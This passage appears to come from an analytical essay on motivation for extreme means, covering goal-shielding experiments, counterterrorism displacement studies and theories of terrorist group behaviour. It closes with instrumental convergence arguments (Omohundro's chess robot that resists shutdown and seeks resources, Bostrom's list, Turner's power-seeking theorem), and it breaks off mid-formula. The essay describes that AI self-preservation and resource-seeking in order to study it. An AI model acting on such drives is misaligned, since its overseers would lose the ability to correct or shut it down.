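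None of this requires a social need. *The Computational Challenges of Pursuing Multiple Goals (2018)* models the pursuit of multiple goals mathematically, as a network linking goals to means, and predicts people's performance from how hard it is to compute the best set of means. Having several goals and taking them all into account would narrow any agent's choices in the same way.

### Hunger and the forgotten diet

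Köpetz's third study tested whether the range of acceptable means widens again when one goal becomes much stronger. She recruited 61 students around lunchtime and kept the 43 who cared about a healthy diet and hadn't eaten lunch. In a word-recognition task, half of them saw words such as "food", "hunger" and "buffet", and the other half saw neutral words. Those who saw the food words then reported slightly more hunger, 5.96 against 5.36 on a 10-point scale. Köpetz treats this difference as greater commitment to the goal of eating. Both groups then chose the foods they wanted right then from a list of ten healthy and ten fattening ones.

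| Words seen first | Healthy foods chosen | Fattening foods chosen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.54 | 1.79 | 5.33 |
| About eating | 3.73 | 3.68 | 7.42 |

Fattening foods made up about 90 percent of the increase. If the students had only become hungrier, they should have wanted more healthy food too, so dieting seems to have stopped ruling out fattening foods for them. The reaction times support this. Students who had seen the eating words took 628 milliseconds to recognize words about dieting after a word about food, compared with 569 after a neutral word, while the other group showed no such slowing.

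The hungry students chose about as many healthy foods as the others, and added pizza and fries. This fits Kruglanski's claim that when one need dominates, people keep their old means of meeting it and add those that other needs had ruled out.

In this study, the test of whether suppressing the diet explained the wider choice was barely statistically significant. Köpetz measured the suppression after the students had chosen their food, and someone who has just picked a burger may prefer not to think about dieting. Words like "buffet" and "restaurant" may also have called rich food to mind without making anyone more committed to eating. She had also excluded students who didn't care about their diet, so the study can't show that the hungry students chose as freely as people with no diet.

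The published version, *The multifinality constraints effect* (Köpetz, Faber and colleagues, 2011), reports five experiments and reaches the same conclusions. It adds that a means can be acceptable if it does no harm to the other goals. A militant who still cares about his family can therefore accept a form of protest that doesn't benefit them, as long as it doesn't harm them.

Köpetz also suggests that the effect could extend to politics. After a terrorist attack, people intent on security might accept almost any policy that promises it, because civil liberties no longer come to mind. She didn't test this, but if she is right, an attack could lead the victims' side to accept a wider range of means too.

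### A worked example

A wider set of acceptable means doesn't imply that anyone will use the new ones. Suppose the man who wants to stop the dam scores each option by how much he thinks it would help and how much it would harm his other goals. Harm to strangers then counts only to the extent that he cares about them.

| Means | Help in stopping the dam | Harm to his other goals |
|---|---|---|
| A: lawsuit | 6 | 0 |
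| B: road blockade | 7 | 4 |
| C: sabotage | 10 | 13 |

As before, *w* is the weight of the dominant goal relative to the others. Each option's value is *w* times its help, minus its harm, and doing nothing has a value of zero.

| *w* | A | B | C | His choice | His choice if C is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | −3 | A | A |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 7 | A | A |
| 3.5 | 21 | 20.5 | 22 | C | A |
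| 5 | 30 | 31 | 37 | C | B |

When *w* is 1, sabotage is worse than doing nothing, so he wouldn't consider it. When *w* is 2, all three options are better than doing nothing, but he still sues. Köpetz mostly measured which options were acceptable in this sense, and a student who marked both salad and pizza as acceptable might still have bought the salad.

Sabotage helps 4 points more than the lawsuit and does 13 points more harm, so he prefers sabotage when 4 × *w* is more than 13, that is, when *w* is above 3.25. Below that, he sues. He never chooses the blockade while sabotage is possible, because the blockade is better than the lawsuit only when *w* is above 4, and at those values sabotage is better than both.

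Suppose guards make sabotage impossible. If *w* is 3.5, he goes back to litigation, but if *w* is 5, he blocks the road, which is also illegal. Two men with these different values of *w* would have behaved identically until then.

Goal shielding can have the same effect as a larger weight. When *w* is 2 and he counts only half the harm, sabotage is worth 13.5 and the lawsuit 12. If he doesn't count the harm at all, whether because he has forgotten it or because someone left it out of the calculation, he chooses sabotage at any weight above zero.

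But if the lawsuit scored 11 for help instead of 6, he would sue at every weight, however much harm he overlooked. Dominance therefore leads to a harmful means only when the agent believes that the harmful means works better than the harmless ones. If the only options are the lawsuit and sabotage, sabotage has to seem more helpful by 13/*w* points, which is 6.5 points when *w* is 2 but only 0.65 when *w* is 20. A small mistake about what works can thus lead a strongly committed person to sabotage, while a less committed person who made the same mistake could still choose the lawsuit.

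### Metal detectors and hijackings

Means substitution, or switching to another means when the first is blocked or becomes harder to use, is easier to study in armed groups than most of the mechanisms discussed so far, because governments have repeatedly made one kind of attack harder on a known date and researchers can count the attacks that followed. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, the economist Walter Enders compares terrorist groups to businesses that try to get the most out of scarce resources. If one kind of attack takes more resources than before, he expects them to switch to similar kinds.

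American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analyzed quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Their model allowed a change in one kind of attack to affect the others, and they examined whether the counts shifted when a policy began. According to Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, they estimated that the detectors led to 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, almost 12 more hostage incidents that did not involve planes, and 7 more assassinations.

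At face value, the increases were larger than the decrease. But the analysis also found that the detectors reduced incidents involving diplomats, so some kinds of attack fell together. The exact numbers are also uncertain. Before 1973 there were just over 16 hijackings a quarter worldwide, and an earlier analysis that Sandler cites put the fall at almost 11.

The same thing seems to have happened at American embassies. After the United States fortified them in October 1976, attacks on its diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and soldiers outside the protected compounds increased. Attackers also got past the detectors with plastic guns and bottles of flammable liquid.

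These figures don't show that the same people switched from one kind of attack to another. Palestinian gunmen had taken Israeli athletes hostage at the Munich Olympics only four months before the detectors arrived, and other groups may have copied them even without the detectors. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, partly avoided this problem by studying only groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors. Across kinds of attack, targets and weapons, they found a mixture of displacement (a shift to other attacks) and its opposite (a fall in attacks that the detectors were not meant to prevent). Research on ordinary crime had already shown that displacement is far from inevitable.

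The evidence that the detectors reduced hijackings is stronger than the evidence about which attacks replaced hijackings. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, rates airport screening as "Promising" for reducing hijackings. A systematic review summarized by Public Safety Canada, a government department, reached a similar conclusion and described displacement to other attacks as possible, but it found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counterterrorism policy.

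All these studies also count only attacks, so groups that gave up hijacking for legal campaigning, like the man with a weight of 3.5, would not appear among the substitutes. The counts include only groups that behaved like the man with a weight of 5, so we can't use them to estimate how common each response was.

Substitution requires a goal that outlasts the blocked means, and an agent who knows of another means and has the resources to use it. It doesn't require a wish for respect or company, or even a dominant goal, since a thief who steals bicycles after cars get better locks is also substituting. Because the agent needs resources to switch, Sandler recommends policies that reduce a group's resources, which should reduce every kind of attack at once.

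A dominant goal may have more effect on which obstacles deter sabotage. When *w* is 5, an extra point of harm to the saboteur's other goals, such as from a longer prison sentence, lowers the value of sabotage by 1, while reducing its expected benefit to the dominant goal by one point lowers that value by 5. Committed attackers should therefore respond more to measures that make attacks likely to fail than to punishment.

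Sandler's evidence fits this prediction. In 1984 the United States introduced sentences of up to life for taking Americans hostage, along with rewards for information about terrorists, and neither had a measurable effect on attacks against Americans. One reason Sandler gives is that people who are prepared to die ignore small changes in risk. But he points out that most of these attacks took place abroad, where the attackers were unlikely to face an American court. The new laws may have added so little to the expected punishment that even less committed attackers would have ignored them.

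### Beliefs about what works

If an agent chooses harmful means because it thinks they work, evidence about how well they work should change what it does. *Testing a rational choice model*, a study of airline hijackings, found that clusters of hijackings led to more attempts only when the hijackings had succeeded. People who were merely imitating news reports should have copied failures as well. But the study included hijackers unconnected to terrorism, so we can't infer from it how someone with a dominant political goal responds to evidence that a favored tactic is failing.

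Governments also supply such evidence when they give in to hostage takers. Sandler argues that each concession leads the hostage takers and others to raise their estimate of how likely the next government is to give in. A group can learn from concessions even if it has no grievance or wounded pride. In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration traded arms for three hostages, although it had promised never to negotiate. Even Israel, which Sandler considers the strictest follower of the no-negotiation policy, has made exceptions.

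Beliefs about peaceful means matter just as much, because in the example the lawsuit's score determined whether any weight could lead the man to choose sabotage. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies (2023)* includes making nonviolent acts easier among the policies that economists have modeled. Raising the lawsuit's score from 6 to 11 would stop him from choosing sabotage at any weight, and he wouldn't switch to the blockade either. Guarding the excavators would still leave him the blockade as an option.

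A government can defeat the purpose of such a reform by introducing it in response to violence. Sandler warns that groups that see a link between attacks and concessions will attack more. If a court had heard the man's case fairly before anyone sabotaged an excavator, the lawsuit would have been more attractive to him, and he would not have learned that sabotage gets results.

An agent without social needs can also hold false beliefs about which means work. But people's social needs influence whom they listen to, so a man who joined a group of saboteurs for company may never hear that someone advanced the same cause by winning a lawsuit.

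### When harm makes a means seem effective

Harm can count against a means, but it can also make people think the means works better, according to *Counterfinality* (Schumpe, Bélanger and colleagues, 2018). The paper builds on an earlier finding called the dilution effect. People who learn that a mouthwash whitens teeth as well as preventing cavities tend to think it does each job less well. One explanation is that a means has a fixed total strength of association with its goals in memory, so adding a goal weakens its association with the others. Schumpe and colleagues propose that harming another goal does the reverse, strengthening the association between the means and the goal it serves.

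They report five studies, none of which involved violence.

| Participants | Possible harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 96 people with tattoos | Pain they remembered | More pain went with a belief that the tattoo had served its purpose better (correlation 0.42) |
| 49 students | A mouthwash labeled "It burns" or "No burn" | Those who expected more burning expected it to kill germs better |
| 200 adults | Similar mouthwash labels | The burning version seemed slightly more effective (correlation 0.14) |
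| 144 adults | A fitness program with milder or worse pain | Pain clearly went with perceived effectiveness only among people who valued both fitness and comfort highly |
| 203 people with tattoos | Damage to a goal they named, such as getting a job | No overall link, but a positive one among people who valued both goals highly |

Schumpe and colleagues acknowledge that the first two samples may have been too small, and the second was small partly because the semester was ending. The last two studies had larger samples but depended on a three-way interaction, in which the effect of harm varies with the importance of two goals at once. Such interactions are hard to estimate reliably with 144 or 203 people. In the second and fourth studies, the important link was between two ratings by the same person, so random assignment doesn't rule out other explanations for it. The third study has the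 clearest evidence that advertising a harm, rather than denying it, changes judgments of effectiveness, but the label accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation.

Even that small effect may reflect a sensible inference, since many people have used antiseptics that sting and may take burning as a sign that a mouthwash is strong. Schumpe and colleagues addressed this in the final tattoo study by asking 48 other people how closely the harm and the benefit were related. The effect remained after they accounted for these ratings. But the participants had already chosen to get tattooed, and people often justify a choice that harmed them by deciding that it was worth it.

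Another explanation is that people resent restrictions. After Dade County, Florida, banned phosphate detergents in 1972, residents of Miami rated them as more effective than did residents of Tampa, where they remained legal. Schumpe and colleagues count this as counterfinality because using the detergents had become illegal, but the original researcher attributed it to reactance, the urge to regain a freedom that has been taken away. *Highly Restrictive Goals Turn Temptations into Multifinal Means* similarly proposes that very strict goals make forbidden things more desirable because indulging in them also satisfies this urge. An agent that didn't mind restrictions wouldn't react this way.

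Ranking one goal above the rest doesn't imply that harmful means work better. In the worked example, harm and help are separate numbers, and raising *w* changes neither. The agent needs a further reason to let one affect the other.

*The Augmentation Effect*, a thesis supervised by Kruglanski, proposes that people infer that a means is especially effective if it harms their other goals. This inference is reasonable when someone well informed has chosen the means despite the harm. For example, a patient may conclude that a painful treatment works because doctors would otherwise have stopped using it. An agent without social needs could make the same inference about a harmful tactic that experienced fighters keep using. But if a man invents his own plan, the fact that it would ruin him is no evidence that it will work.

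If people think harmful means work better even without such evidence, the cause may be a rule of thumb that they apply too widely, or the way human memory stores associations. Schumpe and colleagues leave this open and suggest experiments with goals not previously connected to the means. An experimenter could also tell participants that a lottery had decided which version of a product would hurt. An agent that treated harm as evidence of effectiveness would then ignore the harm, while an effect of association should persist.

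The difference matters for an agent with a strong goal. Suppose the man adds a tenth of a point to the help he expects for every point of harm. He then expects sabotage to score 11.3 for help instead of 10, and he prefers it once *w* exceeds about 2.5 instead of 3.25. Each point of harm still lowers a plan's overall score by one point, but it also raises it by 0.1 × *w*. When *w* is above 10, the increase is larger than the reduction, so he would choose the more harmful of two equally effective plans, which he would not do at any weight without the rule of thumb.

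In the last two studies, harm to another goal made a means seem more effective only when that goal was also important to the person. It isn't clear that this would happen in someone whose other goals have faded from mind. Goal shielding should weaken the effect, because a man who has forgotten his family can't take their suffering as a sign that his plan will work. *The Augmentation Effect* also found that people who were highly committed to a goal saw costly means as less extreme, while reminders of other goals made such means seem more extreme. The rule of thumb may therefore have the most influence on recruits who still care about what they are giving up.

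Schumpe and colleagues suggest that terrorists may be drawn to suicide attacks partly because of the sacrifice they require, but they didn't test this. Such attacks can also be more effective for practical reasons. Sandler points out that the hijackers of 11 September 2001 could steer the planes into buildings because they were willing to die, and that a bomb on board would probably have done less damage on the ground. A planner who valued that damage and regarded the deaths of his own men purely as a loss would give up suicide attacks as soon as he could do the same damage by remote control, whereas one who took the sacrifice as a sign of effectiveness would be reluctant to switch.

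## Whether members of violent groups pursue the cause or the group's rewards

People who join a violent group usually get both a chance to work for its cause and comrades who respect them and keep them company. As long as the group provides both, an outsider can't tell which one a member values more. The difference should show when a member can have only one.

| Event | If the cause is the dominant goal | If respect or company is the dominant goal |
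|---|---|---|
| Violence keeps failing | Members try other means | Members stay and keep fighting |
| A settlement would deliver the cause | Members accept it | Members reject it if it would break up the group |
| The cause succeeds | The group disbands | The group finds a new cause |
| Another source of respect or company appears | Members stay | Members leave |

These predictions hold only if members have accurate beliefs. Members devoted to the cause may keep fighting after ten years of failure because they still expect to succeed, and may refuse a good settlement because they think it is a trick.

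### The strategic case

Many political scientists think terrorists pursue the cause. Under their strategic model, which Martha Crenshaw called the instrumental model, a group has fairly stable political aims, compares the most obvious ways to achieve them, and attacks civilians when it expects that to achieve more than the alternatives. A man who sabotages a dam because he thinks a lawsuit will fail reasons the same way.

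Robert Pape (2003), in *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, applied this idea to suicide attacks, which look like the least calculated form of violence. He collected every such attack he could find from 1980 to 2001, nearly 190 in all. He argued that groups use them to force democracies to give up territory, and that the attacks became more common because groups had learned that they work. The group that used them most, the Tamil Tigers, was a Marxist-Leninist group fighting for an independent Tamil state in Sri Lanka, so religious fanaticism can't explain suicide attacks in general.

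Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues object in *Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (2008) that Pape's data include only cases in which groups used suicide attacks. If nine out of ten such groups were fighting a foreign occupier, that would suggest that occupation leads to suicide attacks, unless the same proportion of groups that never used them were also fighting occupiers. The objection is correct, so Pape's data can't show what makes a group choose suicide attacks over other tactics.

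### Abrahms's seven puzzles

The best-known attack on the strategic model is Max Abrahms's *What Terrorists Really Want* (2008), which describes seven common habits of terrorist groups that he thinks the model can't explain. The last column of the table gives a reason why a group devoted to its cause might have each habit.

| What groups do | An example Abrahms gives | How the cause could still be the dominant goal |
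|---|---|---|
| Attack civilians although it doesn't win their demands | None of 28 well-known campaigns achieved its stated policy goals this way | Members see no better chance |
| Use terrorism early and rarely become peaceful parties | Italian groups used it from the start of a protest wave, when legal protest was possible | Members think legal protest is useless |
| Reject compromise | The al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades stepped up attacks after an Israeli territorial offer in January 2001 | Members don't trust the offer |
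| Change their aims | The Kurdistan Workers' Party moved between jihad, Marxist revolution and a Kurdish homeland | The group changes its message to attract supporters |
| Leave attacks unclaimed | Unknown perpetrators carried out 64 percent of attacks after 1968 | An attack can weaken an enemy even if nobody claims it |
| Attack groups with the same aims | In the mid-1980s the Tamil Tigers killed members of other Tamil groups, not government targets | Leaders think a single command will fight better |
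| Carry on after their grievance ends | Germany's Red Army Faction took up the Palestinian cause when the Vietnam War ended | Vietnam was one part of a wider revolution |

All seven reasons are possible, but each needs its own evidence. If defenders of the strategic model can always explain a group's actions by proposing another belief, the model becomes as hard to refute as the broad version of significance theory.

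Failure is the most important case. Abrahms considers the objection that terrorists overestimate what violence will achieve, and answers that people at war usually learn how strong the other side is within a few years. Terrorists may not learn that quickly, since members of an isolated group can hear the same false report from every comrade. Even his figure of zero successes in 28 campaigns would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10 percent if the campaigns were a random sample, which they weren't. A 5 percent chance might be enough reason to keep fighting for someone who ranks the cause above his life and sees no other way to win.

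But Abrahms also argues that terrorist groups had other ways to pursue their causes. He cites studies that found more terrorist groups in countries with more freedom of speech and assembly, where peaceful campaigning should be easiest. He adds that guerrilla campaigns, which attack soldiers instead of civilians, have won major concessions. A group that cared only about its cause should therefore have switched targets. This seems to be his strongest point against the strategic model, although a weak group may attack civilians because it can't reach soldiers.

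Refusing a settlement is easier to explain as pursuit of the cause. Suppose a deal would give a group 60 percent of what it wants, but its members think there is only an even chance that the government will keep its word once they have disarmed. The deal is then worth 30 percent of their goal. If they expect 35 percent from more fighting, refusing the deal serves the cause. Abrahms replies that bargaining can usually find terms that both sides prefer to deadlock, but each side must also believe that the other will keep them.

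Unclaimed attacks are also hard to explain as a quest for significance, because they don't make anyone a public hero. A wish for companionship explains them better, since comrades know who took part. Abrahms's argument is mainly about companionship, not respect from strangers.

His examples also come from groups that lasted long enough or killed enough people to become well known. Groups that gave up after a year of failure would support the strategic model, but few people have heard of them. Some of his persistent groups have since stopped. The Basque separatist group ETA dissolved in 2018 without winning independence, and the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia signed a peace agreement in 2016. Both took around half a century, so even if they were responding to evidence, they did so slowly.

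### Friends and ideology

Abrahms thinks terrorists are rational people who want strong emotional ties with one another. He thinks this explains all seven habits, because each helps keep the group together. The theory comes from research on ordinary organizations, whose members often care more about solidarity with colleagues than about the organization's official purpose. This reward should be unusually strong in terrorist groups, because shared danger and rejection by outsiders bring members closer together.

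He cites evidence about individuals. Among 1,100 Turkish terrorists, ten times as many said they joined because their friends were members as because of the ideology. A study of 516 detainees at Guantanamo Bay found that knowing a member of al-Qaida predicted involvement in terrorism better than believing in jihad did. In another researcher's interviews with Irish Republican Army members, nearly half did not know about discrimination against Catholics in Northern Ireland, one of the group's main grievances. Accounts from training camps in Afghanistan describe recruits who cared little where they would fight.

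The finding about friends is weaker than it looks. A secret organization can't advertise and has good reason to distrust strangers, so even someone who cared only about the cause would usually need a friend to introduce him. The man who wants to stop the dam would be more likely to join the saboteurs if he knew one, whether or not he enjoyed their company. The Guantanamo study also used summaries from the tribunals that reviewed the detentions, and the military may have held some people because of whom they knew.

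Abrahms argues that socially isolated people are more likely to join violent groups, and that most members had no gainful employment beforehand. The employment claim doesn't fit a comparison in Wolfowicz and colleagues' review, in which Palestinian terrorists were more often employed full-time than the general population. The ignorant IRA members and the undecided trainees are better evidence for his view. Someone who doesn't know what his group is fighting about can hardly have the group's official aim as his dominant goal, though he might still want to drive out the British or avenge a cousin.

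Abrahms also says that the only clear success in counterterrorism since the late 1960s came from attacking the ties between members. In the early 1980s Italy shortened the sentences of Red Brigades prisoners who informed on their comrades, and the group soon collapsed. But informers would ruin any secret organization, whatever its members wanted. The prisoners who took the deal also gave up both the revolution and their friends for freedom, so apparently neither was their dominant goal by then.

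### Leaders, recruits and the organization

Erica Chenoweth, Nicholas Miller and Elizabeth McClellan replied to Abrahms in *What Makes Terrorists Tick* (2009). They welcomed his review of the gaps in the strategic model but thought he went too far in rejecting it. They argued that strategy can explain the seven puzzles once one considers that a group's leaders and the people they depend on may want different things. A leader may reject a settlement because he would lose his position in peacetime, even if every recruit joined for the cause. He may also change the group's aims to keep supporters from leaving.

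This reply supports the claim that terrorists act strategically, but not that they do so to advance the cause. A leader who prolongs a war to stay in charge is acting strategically, but his goal is power or status. Whether that goal is a social need depends on whether he wants power for itself or for what he can do with it.

An organization can also survive after most of the founders who joined for its cause have left. Suppose 100 people form a group to sabotage the dam. Seventy want above all to stop it, and thirty want company. Their attempts keep failing, and each year 30 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second give up and leave. After five years, about 12 people remain who came for the cause and 23 who came for company. The group has carried on after repeated failure, as Abrahms says terrorist groups do, although 70 percent of its founders wanted above all to stop the dam.

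State repression can have the opposite effect if it frightens off everyone except the people most committed to the cause. In both cases, the organization's behavior depends on who has left. Most of Abrahms's seven puzzles are about organizations, so they are decent evidence that violent groups often put survival ahead of their official aims. They don't show what the average member wanted when he joined, or even what he wants now if leaders make the decisions.

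A group's efforts to survive don't necessarily show that its members value each other's company. A group with a distant goal has to exist in order to pursue it, so commitment to the cause could explain some of the same behavior. Cases where survival and the cause clearly conflict count against this explanation. For example, the two rival Algerian independence movements of the 1950s spent their early years attacking each other more than the French, which severely damaged their shared aim.

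### Outbidding

Rivalry of that kind doesn't require hatred or wounded pride. In *Dying to Kill* (2005), the political scientist Mia Bloom argued that groups competing for the same supporters use more extreme violence, especially suicide attacks, to show that they are more capable and committed than their rivals. Political scientists call this outbidding. It may explain why the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine turned to suicide attacks.

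To see why restraint is difficult, suppose two groups depend on the same sympathizers, who donate 10 in total. If both groups attack or neither does, each receives 5. If only one attacks, it receives 8 and the other receives 2. An attack costs 2.

| | The other group holds back | The other group attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **This group holds back** | 5 | 2 |
| **This group attacks** | 6 | 3 |

Each number is what this group has left after paying for any attack. Whatever the other group does, this one is better off attacking. Both therefore attack and end up with 3 each, although they would have had 5 each if both had held back. Both groups want admiration only because it brings them money.

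The example depends on sympathizers rewarding violence. If attacks disgusted them, the group that held back would receive the larger share, and competition would make both groups more peaceful.

Outbidding also depends on each group wanting donors' money for itself. If both groups had the same dominant goal and agreed about how to pursue it, neither would mind if a donor gave to the other, and they would do better to merge. An agent devoted only to its cause should outbid a rival with the same cause only if it thinks the rival would waste the money. Otherwise, competition between groups with the same aims is a sign that they also want to survive or lead.

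Findley and Young (2012), in *More Combatant Groups, More Terror?*, tested outbidding with data on terrorism worldwide from 1970 to 2004. They found little support for the claim that outbidding increases suicide attacks, and even less for the claim that it increases terrorist attacks in general. Later research has produced positive, negative and mixed results. Brym and Araj (2008), in *Palestinian Suicide Bombing Revisited*, dispute the theory even in the Palestinian case, one of its main examples.

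Defenders of outbidding can argue that the tests measured the wrong things. Conrad and Greene argue that competition should make attacks more shocking or inventive, and that most researchers have only counted attacks. Political scientists often measure competition by the number of groups in a conflict, which is crude because two groups may appeal to different people. Nemeth, in *The Effect of Competition on Terrorist Group Operations*, borrows from ecology the idea that organizations compete mainly with others of the same kind. He adds that competition can give groups reasons to use less violence. One possible reason is that a group can save its own resources by leaving the fighting to a rival.

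These arguments are reasonable, but they suggest only that outbidding happens in some conflicts, not that more groups generally means more violence. The Palestinian Front's change of tactics is still a plausible example of outbidding, though one case can't show how often rivalry has this effect.

### Costly demands and free riders

Violent groups often demand sacrifices that don't obviously help the cause, such as unusual dress, dietary rules or years of religious study. To explain similar demands in strict churches and sects, the economist Laurence Iannaccone proposed what economists call the club model, which doesn't assume that only people desperate to belong would accept them.

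In this model, members produce benefits for one another, such as mutual aid, schooling or worship. Free riders take the benefits and contribute little, which makes the group worse for everyone else. The group can't easily see who is committed, but it can demand sacrifices that only committed people will accept. Suppose membership is worth 10 a year to a family that takes a full part and 6 to one that does the minimum. If the rules impose a burden of 8 on each family, the first still gains 2 but the second loses 2, so the second stays away. Rules that forbid outside jobs or friendships also leave members with less to do elsewhere, so they put more into the group.

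Eli Berman and David Laitin applied the model to violent groups such as Hamas and Hezbollah, which also provide local services like health care and education. Anyone involved in a planned attack could sell information about it to the police, who should be willing to pay more when the target is more valuable. A member who would lose benefits worth 20 if the group expelled him won't inform for 15, but he might for 25. Groups that offer their members more, and have already screened out the half-hearted, can therefore attempt attacks that members of a looser group would be tempted to report.

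Religious groups carry out fewer attacks on average than nationalist or communist ones but claim at least as many victims with almost every tactic. This fits the model, but religious groups also differ from the others in their beliefs, and some may simply place fewer limits on whom they kill.

The club model passes the removal test, because the benefits can be medicine and schooling, and a member need not care what anyone thinks of him. The model requires a group that can't observe commitment directly, and a sacrifice that committed members are more willing to make than free riders are. The second condition can fail when someone has a dominant goal. A spy who wants above all to destroy the group will keep its dietary rules as faithfully as anyone, because he barely values what he gives up compared with that goal.

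### Why members leave

Evidence on why people leave comes closest to testing individual motives. Kruglanski and colleagues describe people who left far-right groups after finding them full of intrigue and mutual suspicion, and foreign fighters in Iraq and Syria who ended up cleaning toilets while senior members treated them with contempt. Someone who cared only about the cause would accept menial work if it helped the cause. The intrigue is more ambiguous evidence, because it can make a group worse at fighting as well as unpleasant.

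Members of a violent group sometimes give up violence together. The Egyptian group al-Gama'a al-Islamiyya did so in 1997 on its leaders' initiative. Kruglanski and colleagues note that leaders risk losing status by such a reversal but can bring others with them more easily than ordinary members can. When a whole group stops, its members may have changed their minds about violence, followed people they trusted or stayed with their friends.

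Programmes for detained militants try to use other motives. Saudi Arabia and Singapore involve detainees' families, and several countries have sent religious scholars to argue that Islam forbids what the detainees did. If significance theory is right, a programme should work better when it also gives detainees another way to earn respect, such as a trade. But if the cause is their dominant goal, learning a trade should make no difference unless it changes what they believe about the cause.

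Webber, Chernikova and colleagues (2017), in *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists*, tested this on former Tamil Tigers. The Sri Lankan government detained the fighters who surrendered when the army defeated the Tigers in 2009. According to a summary by the McCain Institute, the rehabilitation programme had educational, vocational and psychosocial parts. The first study compared detainees who received the full programme with those who received a minimal version. After a year, the full programme had significantly reduced extremism. Detainees also felt less insignificant, and those who did were less supportive of extremism and less nostalgic about their time with the Tigers. In the second study, former detainees expressed less extremism than comparable people in the community.

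The result matches the prediction that people leave when they can get respect elsewhere, but it could have other causes. A vocational course also offers an income and a reason to stay out of prison, and either could revive ordinary concerns that the war had pushed aside. The link between feeling significant and holding moderate views is a correlation, so we can't tell from it which came first. Several of the researchers, including Kruglanski and Bélanger, had also helped develop the theory they were testing.

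Detainees' answers are also hard to trust. Those who still supported the Tigers had good reason to hide it from the government holding them, and those who went through the full programme had more opportunity to learn which answers the staff wanted. The comparison after release only reduces this problem, since former fighters probably expected the authorities to keep watching them. According to an article published by Ilankai Tamil Sangam, a Tamil advocacy organization, people suffered horrors in the programme and it reinforced grievances behind the war. If so, participants may have scored low for extremism partly because they were afraid to answer honestly.

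Kruglanski and colleagues found a significant decline in support for the Tigers among former members. They attribute part of it to the group's defeat, independent of rehabilitation, because the defeat ended any hope of the glory that a victory would bring. Two other explanations predict the same decline. A strategic theorist would say that the defeat showed violence could no longer win a Tamil state, and Abrahms could add that it destroyed the group whose company members had valued.

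The comparison between the full and minimal programmes avoids part of this difficulty, because both groups of detainees had lost the same war. If the groups were otherwise similar at the start, the defeat alone can't explain why one group's views changed more, though it may still have been necessary for the change. XCEPT (2022), a research programme on conflict, reviewed prison programmes and described the evidence for the Sri Lankan programme's success as good, but warned that it followed a complete military defeat and may not work elsewhere. None of the studies it reviewed met the highest scientific standard, and it added that researchers in this field rarely manage to interview many participants and follow them for more than five years.

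A detainee whose movement was still fighting, and seemed to be winning, would have to choose between the cause and a respected job. If he took the job and stayed away from the war after his release, that would be much better evidence that he had wanted respect. If he went back to fight, he might have cared more about the cause, or he might have missed his friends. To tell which, one would need to know whether he still went back when his friends had left.

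## What instrumental convergence arguments add

A militant who cared only about his cause would still want much of what a violent group can offer, including money, weapons, information and allies. He would also usually need to stay alive and out of prison. A militant on the opposite side would need most of the same things. Instrumental convergence arguments explain this overlap without assuming a need for respect or belonging, since some means are useful for almost any goal. Computer scientists and philosophers developed these arguments to predict the behavior of AI systems, which might have no social needs.

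Instrumental convergence arguments concern which means are useful to an agent, whereas motivational imbalance concerns how much the agent will sacrifice for its dominant goal. A person could want money for many ordinary purposes and still be unwilling to hurt anyone for it, so evidence for one idea isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

### Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's list

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that an AI system with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully unless its designers take care to prevent it. One of its examples is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) says the robot should try to stay on because it can't play chess when it is switched off. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that the robot would benefit from more computing power, and from money for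 chess books and tutors. The robot would have these reasons to stay on and acquire resources even if nobody gave it a fear of death or a love of money.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless something explicitly counteracts them. His argument requires only that the system have a reason to act this way, as a traveler has a reason to renew a passport, even though the word "drive" suggests an urge like hunger.

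The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual form in 2012. In the version Thorstad (2026) quotes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, an intermediate goal is convergent if reaching it would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such goals. He listed five, and each has exceptions.

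| Intermediate goal | Why it usually helps | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working on its goal | Others would do the work equally well |
| Keeping the same final goals | A future self with different goals would stop pursuing the present ones | A change of goal would win over allies who distrust the old one |
| Better reasoning and information | The agent makes fewer mistakes | Learning costs more than the mistakes would |
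| Better technology | The agent gets more out of the same materials | The agent would never use it |
| Resources | Almost every project uses some | Rivals would punish the agent for taking them |

Some final goals rule out an item on the list. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions agents that aim to use as few resources as possible or to be as unintelligent as possible. Such goals are odd, but they show that convergence is a claim about most goals, not all.

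Sharadin also points out, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it is to promote a goal. The natural answer is that a step promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but that depends on what the step is compared with. If the man who wants to stop a dam spends a month raising money, he is more likely to succeed than if he had done nothing, but perhaps less likely than if he had spent the month interviewing engineers. Money can therefore be useful for almost any goal even when an agent should pursue something else next.

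### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Alexander Turner and four colleagues gave the best-known mathematical version of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which they presented at a conference in 2021. In their model, an agent moves step by step among a finite number of states, each with a reward. The rewards represent the agent's goal. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. An optimal agent maximizes its total reward after this discounting.

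Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there on:

power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (*V* − *R*)

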